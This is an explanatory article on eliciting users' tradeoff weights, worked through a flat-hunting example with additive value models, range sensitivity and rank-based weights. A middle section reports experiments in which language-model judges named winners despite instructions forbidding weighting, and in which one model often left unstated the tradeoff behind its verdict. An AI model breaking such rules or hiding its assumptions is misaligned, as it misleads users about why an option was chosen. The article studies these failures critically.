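# Eliciting a user's tradeoff weights before an AI system makes a recommendation

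## What a tradeoff weight is

A tradeoff weight is a number that represents how much one feature of an option matters to a particular person relative to the option's other features. People need such numbers when no option is best on everything, such as when the cheaper of two flats is farther from work. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations work through hard choices, have collected weights since around 1970, for purposes as different as judging building proposals on the California coast and comparing future systems for the US Air Force.

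The same problem arises for an AI assistant, meaning a system built on a large language model that talks with a user and recommends an option. The assistant can look up the rent, floor area and travel time of every flat on the market. But it can't look up how much extra rent this user would pay to save ten minutes of travel, so it has to ask or guess.

### The additive model

Suppose a user is choosing between three flats and cares about rent, commute and floor area. Each of these is a criterion, a feature on which the user compares the options (many decision analysts say "attribute"). The range of a criterion is the span from its worst to its best level among those options. Here the ranges are $2,000 to $1,400 a month for rent, 60 to 20 minutes for commute, and 40 to 70 m² for floor area.

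Dollars, minutes and square metres can't be added together, so each criterion first needs a value scale, which converts its levels to numbers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The simplest scale is a straight line. A rent of $1,700 is halfway along its range, so it scores 0.5. A 30-minute commute is three quarters of the way from 60 minutes (worst) to 20 minutes (best), so it scores 0.75.

| | Rent | Commute | Floor area | Values | Score |
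|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | $1,400 | 60 min | 55 m² | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Flat B | $2,000 | 20 min | 70 m² | 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |
| Flat C | $1,700 | 30 min | 40 m² | 0.5, 0.75, 0 | 0.475 |

The scores come from the additive model, the standard model in this field:

V(a) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(aᵢ)

In this formula, aᵢ is the level of option a on criterion i, vᵢ is the value scale for that criterion, and wᵢ is its weight. The weights sum to 1, so scores run from 0 for a flat that is worst on every criterion to 1 for a flat that is best on every criterion. If this user's weights are 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commute and 0.2 for floor area, flat A scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60 and comes first.

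Since vᵢ rises from 0 to 1 as a criterion goes from its worst level to its best, wᵢ is the amount that this change, which decision analysts call a swing, adds to the score. With everything else unchanged, cutting the commute from 60 minutes to 20 adds 0.3, and cutting the rent from $2,000 to $1,400 adds 0.5. "The weight of commute" is therefore imprecise. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, recommends speaking of the weight of the swing, because people who hear the shorter phrase wonder how something as serious as safety can have such a low weight.

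### Exchange rates, and why the range matters

Weights imply prices. A weight of 0.3 spread over 40 minutes is 0.0075 per minute of commute. A weight of 0.5 spread over $600 is about 0.00083 per dollar of rent. Dividing one by the other gives the exchange rate:

(0.3 / 40) ÷ (0.5 / 600) = $9 of monthly rent per minute of commute

The same calculation for floor area gives $8 per square metre. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls this kind of exchange rate a value trade-off, meaning how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. An exchange rate is also much easier to challenge than a weight. Few people know whether 0.3 is the right weight for their commute, but most can say whether they would pay $90 a month to save ten minutes.

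The comparison of the flats also works in dollars. Flat B costs $600 a month more than Flat A. In return, the user gets 40 fewer minutes, worth $360, and 15 more square metres, worth $120. These gains total $480, which is $120 less than the extra cost. This procedure, known as pricing out, goes back to the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) illustrates it with a young doctor who finds $100,000 in Los Angeles exactly as good as $120,000 in Ann Arbor, so the difference in location is worth $20,000 to the doctor.

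Each weight is an attribute's share of the total dollar value of the three swings. The swing in rent is worth $600, the swing in commute is worth 40 × $9 = $360, and the swing in floor area is worth 30 × $8 = $240. The total is $1,200, so the weights are 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commute and 0.2 for floor area.

If another tenant takes Flat B, the two remaining flats span $1,400 to $1,700, 30 to 60 minutes and 40 to 55 m². The user still thinks a minute is worth $9 and a square metre $8, but the swings shrink to $300, $270 and $120, so the weights become about 0.43, 0.39 and 0.17. The weight on commute has risen by almost a third, although the user's preferences haven't changed. An assistant that kept the old weights on the new ranges would value a minute at $6 instead of the user's $9.

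Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) make the same point in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*. They imagine a tenant who values $20 off the rent as much as living 10 miles closer to work. If $20 is a tenth of the rent scale and 10 miles is half of the distance scale, rent needs five times the weight of distance. If 10 miles is the entire distance scale, rent needs ten times the weight.

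### Importance, limits and curves

People usually talk about the importance of a criterion without specifying the range over which it varies. Morton argues that people can say how important one criterion is relative to another, but that the question is meaningless. "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" has no proper answer, but a person can sensibly say how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that the word "importance" misleads people, since a remark like "money is always the most important consideration" suggests a priority that holds whatever the options are.

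Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, shows this going wrong for a car buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Stretching that $200 gap over the whole value scale makes the cheapest car win, although it beats neither rival on anything except price. The buyer presumably meant that price matters a lot over the usual differences in car prices. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that real people make this mistake. Their direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range. Weights from swing weighting, in which people judge the worst-to-best steps themselves, did respond, though less than they should. Monat would keep the importance ratings but take the range from the buyer's experience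 instead of from the options at hand, so the weight would still depend on a range.

A hard limit is different from a weight. A user who will pay "no more than $1,800" has ruled out Flat B, however short its commute. *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making* (Edwards, 1976) handles limits by dropping the options that break them. A weight can't replace this step, because however heavy the weight on rent, a flat at $1,810 loses only a little to one at $1,800, and a shorter commute can make up the difference. The limit also doesn't determine how the user trades rent against commute below $1,800, so the choice between Flats A and C still needs weights.

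It is not always obvious which of the two a user has given. In an earlier paper with Fasolo, Morton noted that people often unknowingly use simple rules to avoid trading one aim against another. "$1,800" may be all the user can afford, or it may be a way to avoid thinking about the tradeoff. Asking whether the user would consider a flat at $1,810 with half the commute should usually show which it is.

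Weights are also easy to confuse with the shape of the value scale. Morton's house buyer cares more about getting the price down from £220,000 to £180,000 (50 points out of 100) than from £160,000 to £120,000 (about 30). Suppose the flat-hunter feels similarly about rent and gives $1,700 a value of 0.7 instead of 0.5. Flat C's score rises from 0.475 to 0.575 and passes Flat B's, even though no weight has changed. The exchange rate between commute and rent now also depends on the rent. A minute of commute is worth about $6.40 of rent above $1,700 and $15 below it, because each dollar matters more when the rent is already high.

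Edwards thought straight lines were good enough whenever more of an attribute is always better or always worse, and reported that the resulting scores typically correlate above 0.99 with scores from the true curves. This suggests that straight lines rank a long list of options well overall, but they can still put two close options in the wrong order, as the reversal of Flats B and C shows.

### When adding is legitimate

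A sum is the right model only if the user's tradeoffs between some criteria do not depend on the levels of the rest. Decision analysts call this condition preferential independence. For example, if cutting a minute from the commute is worth $9 to the user in a small flat, it must also be worth $9 in a large one. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that an additive score can rank the options as the user does if and only if preferential independence holds for every group of criteria. His proof assumes three or more criteria, consistent preferences and some technical conditions.

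*Separability*, a chapter from a university course, describes a case where weights fail that could easily come up in a search for a flat. When both flats are £500 a month, a renter prefers 50 m² in the centre to 40 m² at the beach. When both are £400, the same renter prefers the one at the beach. No set of weights can reproduce both choices, because the rent adds the same amount to both flats' scores in each pair and so cannot change their order. Asking about one criterion at a time would not reveal the problem, because this renter may well prefer lower rent and more space in every case. It appears only when two criteria vary together and the comparison is repeated at a different level of the third.

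When the value of one criterion depends on another, a better list of criteria sometimes fixes the problem. Morton imagines a buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, but cares much less about one if the other is there. Scoring the two separately overrates a house with both. Replacing them with a single criterion, facilities for exercise, avoids this.

Smith and Dyer add a condition that practitioners often overlook. Someone who draws a value scale for one criterion on its own assumes that an improvement on it feels equally large whatever the levels of the other criteria. In their example, a person values health more the longer the life it comes with, so value is quality of health multiplied by length of life. Asked for the midpoint between a health quality of 0.2 and one of 1, this person would naturally say 0.6. But an additive score needs a midpoint of about 0.45 to rank options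 correctly, because a product becomes a sum only when you take logarithms. An additive model that uses 0.6 can therefore rank options wrongly, even though the tradeoffs between any two criteria are stable.

Edwards granted that strict independence between criteria is hard to satisfy, but argued that judgments are noisy anyway and that fairly large violations seldom change the ranking, provided the direction of preference on each criterion stays the same. He conceded that the weighted sum is a worse approximation when options that do well on one criterion tend to do badly on others. Shortlists of flats tend to be like this, because flats that are cheap, close and large have already been taken. So an assistant has some reason to ask about an interaction it suspects instead of assuming the weighted sum is accurate enough without it.

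### Where the method comes from, and what an assistant needs it for

Methods for eliciting weights come from two traditions. In the more careful one, set out in Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a person adjusts hypothetical options until two of them are equally good, and the analyst calculates the weights from the answers. Edwards distrusted such questions because, in his experience, they produced unreliable answers and bored busy people, who then either gave up or accepted whatever the sequence of questions suggested. In his alternative, SMART, the person gives the least important criterion 10 points and rates the others as multiples of it. Dividing each rating by the total gives the weights. This is quick, but it brings back the ambiguous word "importance". Edwards knew that the ratings had to match the value scales, and wrote that people usually need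 careful instruction to understand this. *SMARTS and SMARTER* (Edwards and Barron, 1994) presented improved versions of the method.

A person choosing among a few options can manage without weights. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant who chooses among five offices by making a few direct swaps, such as an extra $250 a month for 250 more square feet. They also explain that this method does not scale, because the number of hard questions grows with the number of options and the questioning starts again when a new office comes on the market. An assistant watching hundreds of listings has both problems every day. Once it has the user's exchange rates, it can score a new flat without asking more questions, as long as those rates still hold at that flat's rent, size and other attributes.

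The assistant could also skip the questions and weight all criteria equally. *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978) reviews a long line of work in which equal weights did about as well as any others. It also explains that this result does not carry over to choices like this one because it depends on criteria that rise and fall together or are unrelated. Once you remove every option that some other option matches or beats on all criteria, those that remain are good in one respect largely because they are bad in another. With equal weights, Flat B scores 0.67 and Flat A 0.50, so the assistant would recommend Flat B. By the user's own exchange rates, that is a mistake worth $120 a month.

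## Deciding whether to ask, and how precise the answer must be

An assistant that recommends a flat without asking about tradeoffs falls back on some default weighting. If it recommends Flat A over Flat B, it treats $600 of rent as worth more than 40 minutes of commuting and 15 m² combined, even if it never made that comparison explicitly. Several recent experiments give an idea of what these defaults look like.

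### What models do when nobody states the weights

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied language models acting as judges that compare two texts on a list of criteria and name the better one. Their benchmark, TradeoffBench, uses five pass-or-fail criteria, including correctness and concision. In its simplest version, the judge sees only a list of which text, if either, has the advantage on each criterion, not the texts themselves. The instructions forbid the judge from weighting or prioritizing criteria, or deciding by majority vote. A text wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When each text is better on something, the judge must answer that the winner is undetermined.

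Pan and colleagues ran six open-weight models on this task with step-by-step reasoning switched off. All six correctly judged the 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and the 289 with identical scores. On the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, they still named a winner in 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B) of cases. Many of these verdicts depended on which text came first, but in 577 cases a model chose the same text in both orders, and it was always the text ahead on more criteria. With pass-or-fail criteria, counting wins gives the same result as weighting the criteria equally, so the models' consistent choices matched a weighting that their instructions had ruled out.

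Reasoning nearly eliminates this error. With it switched on, three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. However, following a rule against tradeoffs is easier than noticing that a verdict depends on a tradeoff when no such rule is given. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, the full texts of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the rule in the prompt, it never named a winner. When the prompt left tradeoffs unspecified, it named a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those (29.8% of the 400) it did not state the tradeoff its verdict relied on. The output format also differed between the two conditions, so the missing rule may not explain the whole gap.

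These models were judging short, artificial texts and, unlike an assistant, had no user to ask, so the 29.8% doesn't estimate how often assistants hide their assumptions from users. It does show that a capable model can leave a tradeoff unstated even when it has correctly identified the conflict.

Shopping agents are closer to the case of the flats. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, placed 17 models in a simulated online shop with two similar products open in separate tabs, and told them to put the better one in the cart. The prompt gave no information about the user's preferences. For 14 of the models, a higher customer rating raised the probability of choosing a product by 34 to 81 percentage points. For 30 people choosing between the same products, the increase was 5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the ratings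 differed, a lower price had a smaller effect than a higher rating (15 to 34 points in 13 models). When the ratings were equal, the effect of price was much larger, reaching 93 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Most of these agents seem to have looked at the ratings first and used the price to break ties.

Cherep and colleagues found that small gaps in price or rating were enough to sway the agents, and that much larger gaps added little. This is a reason to doubt that an agent has a sensible exchange rate built in. Someone who values each minute saved on a commute at $9 would pay $90 to save ten minutes but not $200, so applying that rate requires attention to how many minutes and dollars are at stake.

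Cherep and colleagues then gave six of the models a one-line profile of the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget." The criterion mentioned in the profile dominated the choice, and the models largely stopped responding to the others. A flat-hunter who mentions a tight budget presumably wants the assistant to put more weight on rent, but probably not to accept any commute to save $20. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

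More recent models also react strongly to incidental context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. On average, the models chose the expensive product more than twice as often when a sentence before the question presented the purchase as a pleasure rather than a practical matter. The largest effect came from describing the purchase as a treat after a small reward instead of an ordinary, practical purchase, which made the models about three and a half times as likely to choose the expensive product. Even paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised its share by 36%.

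People react to such cues too, and a user who calls something a treat has arguably told the assistant something useful. If so, the cue should lead the model to give more weight to quality and less to price. Sun and colleagues tested this by varying price and quality separately in ten of the models. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both shifts, and 12% showed the reverse of both. Within a fixed context, the models responded to price and quality in the expected directions. Doubling the expensive product's relative price cut its share by 15 points, and doubling its relative quality raised it by 44. But changing the context changed their choices without consistently shifting the rate at which they traded price against quality. An assistant might therefore recommend a different flat after a user mentions a recent promotion, and a higher value per square metre could not explain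 the change.

### Asking a model to supply the weights

A designer could at least make the default visible by having the model write down weights before it compares the options. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, examined this practice in healthcare, where teams of language models sometimes stand in for patients, doctors and managers. In one experiment, models playing three roles in an outpatient clinic rated the importance of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. The ratings differed by role and responded to the clinic's circumstances, as one would hope. But three rounds of discussion sometimes erased or even reversed the differences between roles, while simply averaging the ratings preserved them.

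In the other experiment, models chose between two ways of running an emergency department, which differed in average waiting time and in the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. The choices depended mainly on which option came first. Waiting time and opening hours helped predict new choices in only two of six combinations of model and role. Weights fitted to such choices would mostly reflect the order of the options.

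Weighting criteria explicitly can make some models more accurate on questions that have a correct answer. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had models solve legal problems with the analytic hierarchy process, a method that derives weights from comparisons between pairs of criteria. The models chose the criteria, set the weights and scored the answers. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 78.3%, and to 81.7% with an automatically assembled team of agents, while Mistral and Llama 3 became less accurate. For the human benchmark, Han and colleagues had to discard 12 of 20 sets of annotations by law students because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent.

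We can infer little about flats from a gain in legal accuracy, because no answer key exists for how much a particular user dislikes commuting. Boresta and colleagues checked whether the models' weights were stable and sensible, but not whether they matched those of real patients or doctors. A model's weights could still be a reasonable first guess about an unknown user, if the assistant presents them as a guess.

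### Whether a model can report the weights it used

To present a guess honestly, the assistant must be able to identify what it assumed. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, measured how well models can identify the weights behind their choices. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between options of one kind, such as condos or refrigerators, and gave each character random weights on five criteria. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing the models the weights. They estimated the weights each model was using from its later choices, and asked the models to report those weights in separate conversations.

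The reported weights correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations were close to zero for versions without the fine-tuning, so the models were not just guessing what most people want. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. For preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models, it raised them from 0.46 and 0.40 to 0.71 and 0.70. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

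A correlation of 0.5 means that the reports account for only a quarter of the variation in the actual weights, and 0.75 for a little over half. That is impressive as a finding about self-knowledge, but a poor basis for telling a user "I valued your commute at $9 a minute". It is also unclear what produces the reports. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models may be recalling stored facts about themselves instead of observing a decision as they make it. For disclosure, the source of a report matters less than its accuracy, although a stored fact could miss a shift caused by something in the conversation, such as the word "treat".

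An assistant can avoid the problem by fixing the weights first and having ordinary software rank the options with the additive model, using the same weights the user sees. Pan and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the language model may help score the criteria or elicit the tradeoffs, but a fixed procedure uses them to determine the option, and a log records every added assumption.

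### When the weights hardly matter

Sometimes one option is better than another whatever the weights are. Suppose the search also turns up a flat at $1,500 with a 60-minute commute and 50 m². Flat A is cheaper and larger, and the commute is the same. Decision analysts say Flat A dominates the new flat because it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The assistant can drop the new flat without asking the user anything.

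Dominance can settle many comparisons. Pan and colleagues applied it to HUMAINE, a collection of human judgments of AI conversations on four criteria, and found a winner in 78% of 30,425 comparisons. Where people had also named an overall winner, their choice differed from the dominance result only 0.9% of the time. The researchers then let each criterion's weight range from 0.20 to 0.40 and named a winner only if it won under every permitted set of weights. This settled another 2.5% of the comparisons, with 3.9% disagreement among the new cases. So rough limits on the weights can sometimes replace exact values, with some loss of accuracy.

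However, the scores must be the user's own. In another dataset, MultiPref, dominance based on a person's own scores contradicted that person's overall verdict in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When Pan and colleagues substituted the average scores of three other people, the figure was 28.8%. Rent and floor area are the same for everyone, but an assistant that scores "pleasant neighbourhood" from other people's reviews may see dominance where the user would not.

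Equal weights are the next simplest option. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that a weighted sum can predict well even if nobody has optimised the weights. In one of his examples, about psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, equal weights on test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college gave predictions that correlated 0.48 with later faculty ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for statistically fitted weights on new data and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings, although the last figure is based on only 23 students. Dawes explained that people are good at picking out what matters but bad at combining it, and that fitted weights are unstable unless there are some 15 to 20 observations for each predictor.

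Dawes, however, was predicting an outcome for a whole group of students, whereas a flat-hunter has to pick one flat. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argued that this difference undermines the case for equal weights because, as John and Edwards also argued, once the dominated options are gone, options that do better on one criterion tend to do worse on others.

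McClelland calculated how much value is lost by using equal weights in such cases. In one example, the available options lie on the quarter circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, where x₁ and x₂ are the scores on two criteria. A person with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25 should choose the option that scores 0.95 and 0.32, worth 0.79 in total. Using equal weights leads to the option that scores 0.71 on both, which gives this person 90% of the achievable value. Reversing the two weights gives only about 60%. But any estimate of the smaller weight between 0.1 and 0.4 preserves at least 95%, so in this example a rough answer that ranks the criteria correctly is almost as good as an exact one.

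The loss from using equal weights depends on the options. When one option is nearly the best on both criteria, the loss is under 10% whatever the person's true weights are. When every gain on one criterion costs almost as much on the other, the loss can reach 11% even if the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4. McClelland also cites a comparison of 24 cars on 11 criteria, with weights from the Automobile Club of Southern California. The car ranked first under equal weights was worth 59 points by the club's own weights, while the best car was worth 68. Using weights based only on the criteria's order of importance led to the best car.

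### Weights from a ranking

Ranking the criteria is easier than assigning numbers to them. Several formulas turn a ranking into surrogate weights, which are numerical weights computed from the order alone. The best known gives rank order centroid weights. Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, state it as follows for N criteria, where i = 1 is the top rank:

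wᵢ = (1/N) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/N)

For three criteria, the top-ranked criterion gets a weight of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.611, the second gets (1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.278 and the third gets (1/3)/3 = 0.111. These are the average weights across all sets that fit the ranking, if each set is equally likely. The user has to rank the swings, such as a change in rent from $2,000 to $1,400, because ranking the criteria by "importance" would have the flaw described in the previous section.

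Other formulas spread the weight more evenly. Rank sum weights for three criteria are in the proportions 3:2:1. The sum reciprocal formula blends these with weights proportional to 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The equal ratio method makes each weight a fixed fraction, here 0.716, of the one above it. If the user ranks the rent swing first, commute second and floor area third, the flats score as follows:

| Weights | Rent, commute, area | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C |
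|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.500 | **0.667** | 0.417 |
| Equal ratio | 0.449, 0.321, 0.230 | **0.564** | 0.551 | 0.465 |
| Rank sum | 0.500, 0.333, 0.167 | **0.583** | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.522, 0.304, 0.174 | **0.609** | 0.478 | 0.489 |
| Rank order centroid | 0.611, 0.278, 0.111 | **0.667** | 0.389 | 0.514 |
| The user's own | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | **0.600** | 0.500 | 0.475 |

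Flat A scores highest under all four rank-based formulas, but Flat B scores highest under equal weights, so the assistant needs at least one answer from the user. The equal ratio method comes close to a tie, which suggests that the ranking may not be enough. If every set of weights that fits the ranking is equally likely, Flat A is best in about 78% of them, Flat B in 12% and Flat C in 10%.

Researchers disagree about which formula is best, largely because their tests simulate people's weights differently. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, compared three formulas and found that rank order centroid weights identified the best option most accurately. Such simulations draw "true" weights at random and check how often the surrogate weights lead to the same choice. Danielson and Ekenberg object that the method of drawing the weights largely decides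 the outcome. The centroid formula does well if the simulated person shares out a fixed number of points, but rank sum does better if the person rates each criterion freely and the ratings are then rescaled to sum to 1.

Burk and Nehring (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, avoided this problem by using a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited in real decisions. Sum reciprocal weights were closest to the elicited weights on average, and equal ratio weights did as well on three of the four measures. The centroid formula did relatively poorly. This is stronger evidence about people's weights than the simulations provide, because the simulations assume what those weights look like. But the main measure was distance from the elicited weights, and a formula can produce somewhat inaccurate weights and still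 pick the right flat, as the centroid formula does here.

Asking for numerical weights takes more effort than asking for a ranking, but it can lead to better decisions. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (Jia, Fischer and Dyer, 1998) simulates people who know their weights but report them with random error. Ratio judgments, such as "this swing matters twice as much as that one", led to better decisions than rankings when the error was small or moderate, and to equally good ones when it was large. Both were much better than equal weights in every case. The paper concludes that ratios are usually worth the time and that rankings are a good fallback. However, the simulation assumes that the errors cancel out on average. Fischer found that people's direct ratings ignore the range, which shifts the errors in one direction, and ratios may lose their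 advantage under that kind of error.

### The $480 threshold

For a choice between particular flats, the assistant can often ask for less than a full set of weights. Suppose it already knows that the user values the swing in floor area, from 40 to 70 m², at 40% of the swing in rent, or $240 a month. Set the weight of rent to 1, that of area to 0.4 and that of commute to an unknown c. The weights needn't sum to 1 here, because rescaling them all doesn't change the order of the flats. The scores are:

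- Flat A: 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2
- Flat B: c + 0.4
- Flat C: 0.5 + 0.75c

Flats A and B tie when c = 0.8. Flat C never comes first, because it beats Flat A only when c is above 0.93 and Flat B only when c is below 0.4. The rent swing is $600, so the tie occurs when the commute swing is worth 0.8 × $600 = $480. The assistant therefore only needs to know whether the user would pay more than $480 a month to cut the commute from 60 minutes to 20. If so, it should recommend Flat B, and otherwise Flat A.

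Pricing out gives the same figure. Subtracting the $120 that the extra floor area is worth from the $600 difference in rent leaves $480, or $12 a minute. At $9 a minute, the user in the example would pay only $360. An estimate of this rate could be almost a third too high and still lead to the right flat.

The value of floor area doesn't need to be exact either. The threshold is $600 minus half the value of the area swing. As that value rises from $180 to $300, the threshold falls only from $510 to $450, so a user who would pay $360 should still take Flat A. If the swing is worth less than about $171, the assistant would also have to consider Flat C.

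Mistakes near the threshold also cost little. If the user would pay $500 for the shorter commute, recommending Flat A loses them only $20 a month. Decision analysts call this loss regret, which is the value a person gives up by taking the recommended option instead of the best one. A user who would pay only $360 loses $120 a month by taking Flat B, or $1,440 over a year's lease. That easily justifies a question that takes half a minute to answer. A choice between two brands of jam would not justify the question, so the assistant could pick one and mention what it assumed.

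How precise the answer must be depends on which flats are available. "Less than $480" is enough to choose between these three, but suppose a fourth appears at $1,650 with a 35-minute commute and 55 m². It is as large as Flat A and costs $250 more for a commute 25 minutes shorter, so it is better than Flat A only if the user would pay more than $10 a minute. Knowing that the user would pay less than $12 a minute is no longer enough. At $9 a minute, Flat A is still better, but only by $25 a month.

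## Fixing the ranges before asking about importance

The $480 question specifies the change at stake, a commute of 20 minutes instead of 60. If the assistant asks only "How important is your commute?", it can't tell what change the answer refers to. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) quotes Keeney calling insensitivity to ranges "the most common critical mistake". This mistake matters most when the options change after the user has answered.

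### What should happen when a range changes

Suppose the landlord of Flat B cuts the rent from $2,000 to $1,700. Rents now run from $1,400 to $1,700, which is half the old range, while the ranges for commute and floor area stay the same. The user still values a minute at $9 and a square metre at $8, so the weight of rent relative to the other two should halve.

To update the weights, multiply each one by its new range divided by its old range, then rescale them to sum to 1. If Rᵢ is the old range and rᵢ the new one, the new weight is:

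wᵢ′ = wᵢ(rᵢ/Rᵢ) / Σ wⱼ(rⱼ/Rⱼ)

The weight on rent goes from 0.5 to 0.25, and the other two stay at 0.3 and 0.2. The three weights now add up to 0.75, so dividing each by 0.75 gives 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267. The price of a minute is still (0.4/40) ÷ (0.333/300) = $9.

If the assistant keeps the old weights, the price of a minute falls to (0.3/40) ÷ (0.5/300) = $4.50, the price of a square metre falls from $8 to $4, and the assistant recommends the wrong flat. Flat B now costs only $300 a month more than Flat A, and the user values its shorter commute and extra space at $480, so it is better by $180 a month. But with the old weights, Flat A still scores 0.60 and Flat B 0.50, as they did before the rent cut, because Flat B still has the highest rent on the list and so still gets 0 for rent.

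The formula assumes straight-line value scales. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt derive a more general rule that multiplies the old weight by the fraction of the old value scale that the new range covers. For the user from the first section who gives a rent of $1,700 a value of 0.7, the range from $1,400 to $1,700 covers only 0.3 of the scale. The weights become about 0.23, 0.46 and 0.31, and a minute is worth $15, as it always was to this user at rents below $1,700.

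### What people do when a range changes

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people make this adjustment themselves. Twenty students at the University of Southern California used Edwards's SMART method to weight six criteria for choosing an apartment and six for siting a liquefied natural gas plant. They then repeated both tasks with a wider or narrower range on one criterion. For the apartments, that criterion was the number of break-ins a year, which went up to 20 in one version and 15 in the other. The students had instructions to take the ranges into account.

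Of the 40 revised weights, 19 moved in the right direction, 16 moved in the wrong direction and 5 stayed the same. Only one was correct, and most of the 19 moved too little. However, the correct changes were typically under 20%, so random variation in the answers could have hidden some real adjustment. The errors changed which option came first in only 3 of the 40 cases.

A second experiment made the change much more obvious. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt showed 69 students three cars that differed in fuel economy and in how heavy they were. They told the students that the experimenter gave fuel economy twice the weight of the other criterion, and then that someone had found a way to double every car's miles per gallon. The ratio should therefore go from 2:1 to 4:1, giving weights of 0.8 and 0.2. When the researchers asked 34 of the students whether the weights should change, 24 said no and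 5 gave the exact answer. The other 35 read a version that implied a change was needed, and only 7 of them moved the weights in the right direction. The researchers suspected that this wording had confused people.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found that people adjust too little. They introduced the range sensitivity index, which is 1 when a person adjusts a weight fully and 0 when the person doesn't adjust it at all. The index uses w/(1 − w), the weight of one criterion relative to all the others combined:

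index = (actual change in w/(1 − w)) ÷ (required change in w/(1 − w))

After the rent cut, the weight on rent should fall from 0.5 to 0.333, so w/(1 − w) should fall from 1 to 0.5. If a user lowers the weight only to 0.4, the ratio falls to 0.667. This drop of 0.333 is two thirds of the required 0.5, so the index is 0.67.

Monat collected the index values that researchers had reported up to 2009. In Von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments, the index ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. The bias was smaller when they inferred weights by regression than when people directly stated how many times as important one criterion was as another.

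Fischer found that people's sensitivity to ranges depends on how they are asked for their weights. In the design that Baron describes, people weighed a job's starting salary, which ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, against vacation days, which ranged from 10 to 20 in one version and from 5 to 25 in the other. The index was 0.12 for direct weighting, in which people simply rate importance, 0.62 for swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 for tradeoff questions, in which people adjust one level until two changes matter equally. Fischer proposed that the more a task makes people compare changes on one criterion with changes on another, the more they notice the ranges.

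The table applies these values to the rent cut, assuming that the original weights were right and that the weights for commute and floor area stay in a 3:2 ratio. Flat B costs $300 more than Flat A, so the assistant should recommend it only if its shorter commute and extra space are worth more than that.

| Index | Where it comes from | Weight of rent | Price of a minute | Value of Flat B's advantages | Recommended |
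|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Old weights kept | 0.500 | $4.50 | $240 | Flat A |
| 0.12 | Direct weighting | 0.485 | $4.79 | $255 | Flat A |
| 0.34 | Mean in Von Nitzsch and Weber | 0.454 | $5.42 | $289 | Flat A |
| 0.62 | Swing weighting | 0.408 | $6.52 | $348 | Flat B |
| 0.78 | Tradeoff questions, highest value | 0.379 | $7.38 | $393 | Flat B |
| 1 | Full adjustment | 0.333 | $9.00 | $480 | Flat B |

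The recommendation changes at an index of 0.4, so swing weighting is good enough here and direct weighting isn't, but that won't always be true. Monat calculates that for the three nearly identically priced cars in the first section, the cheapest car would still rank first even at an index of 0.62.

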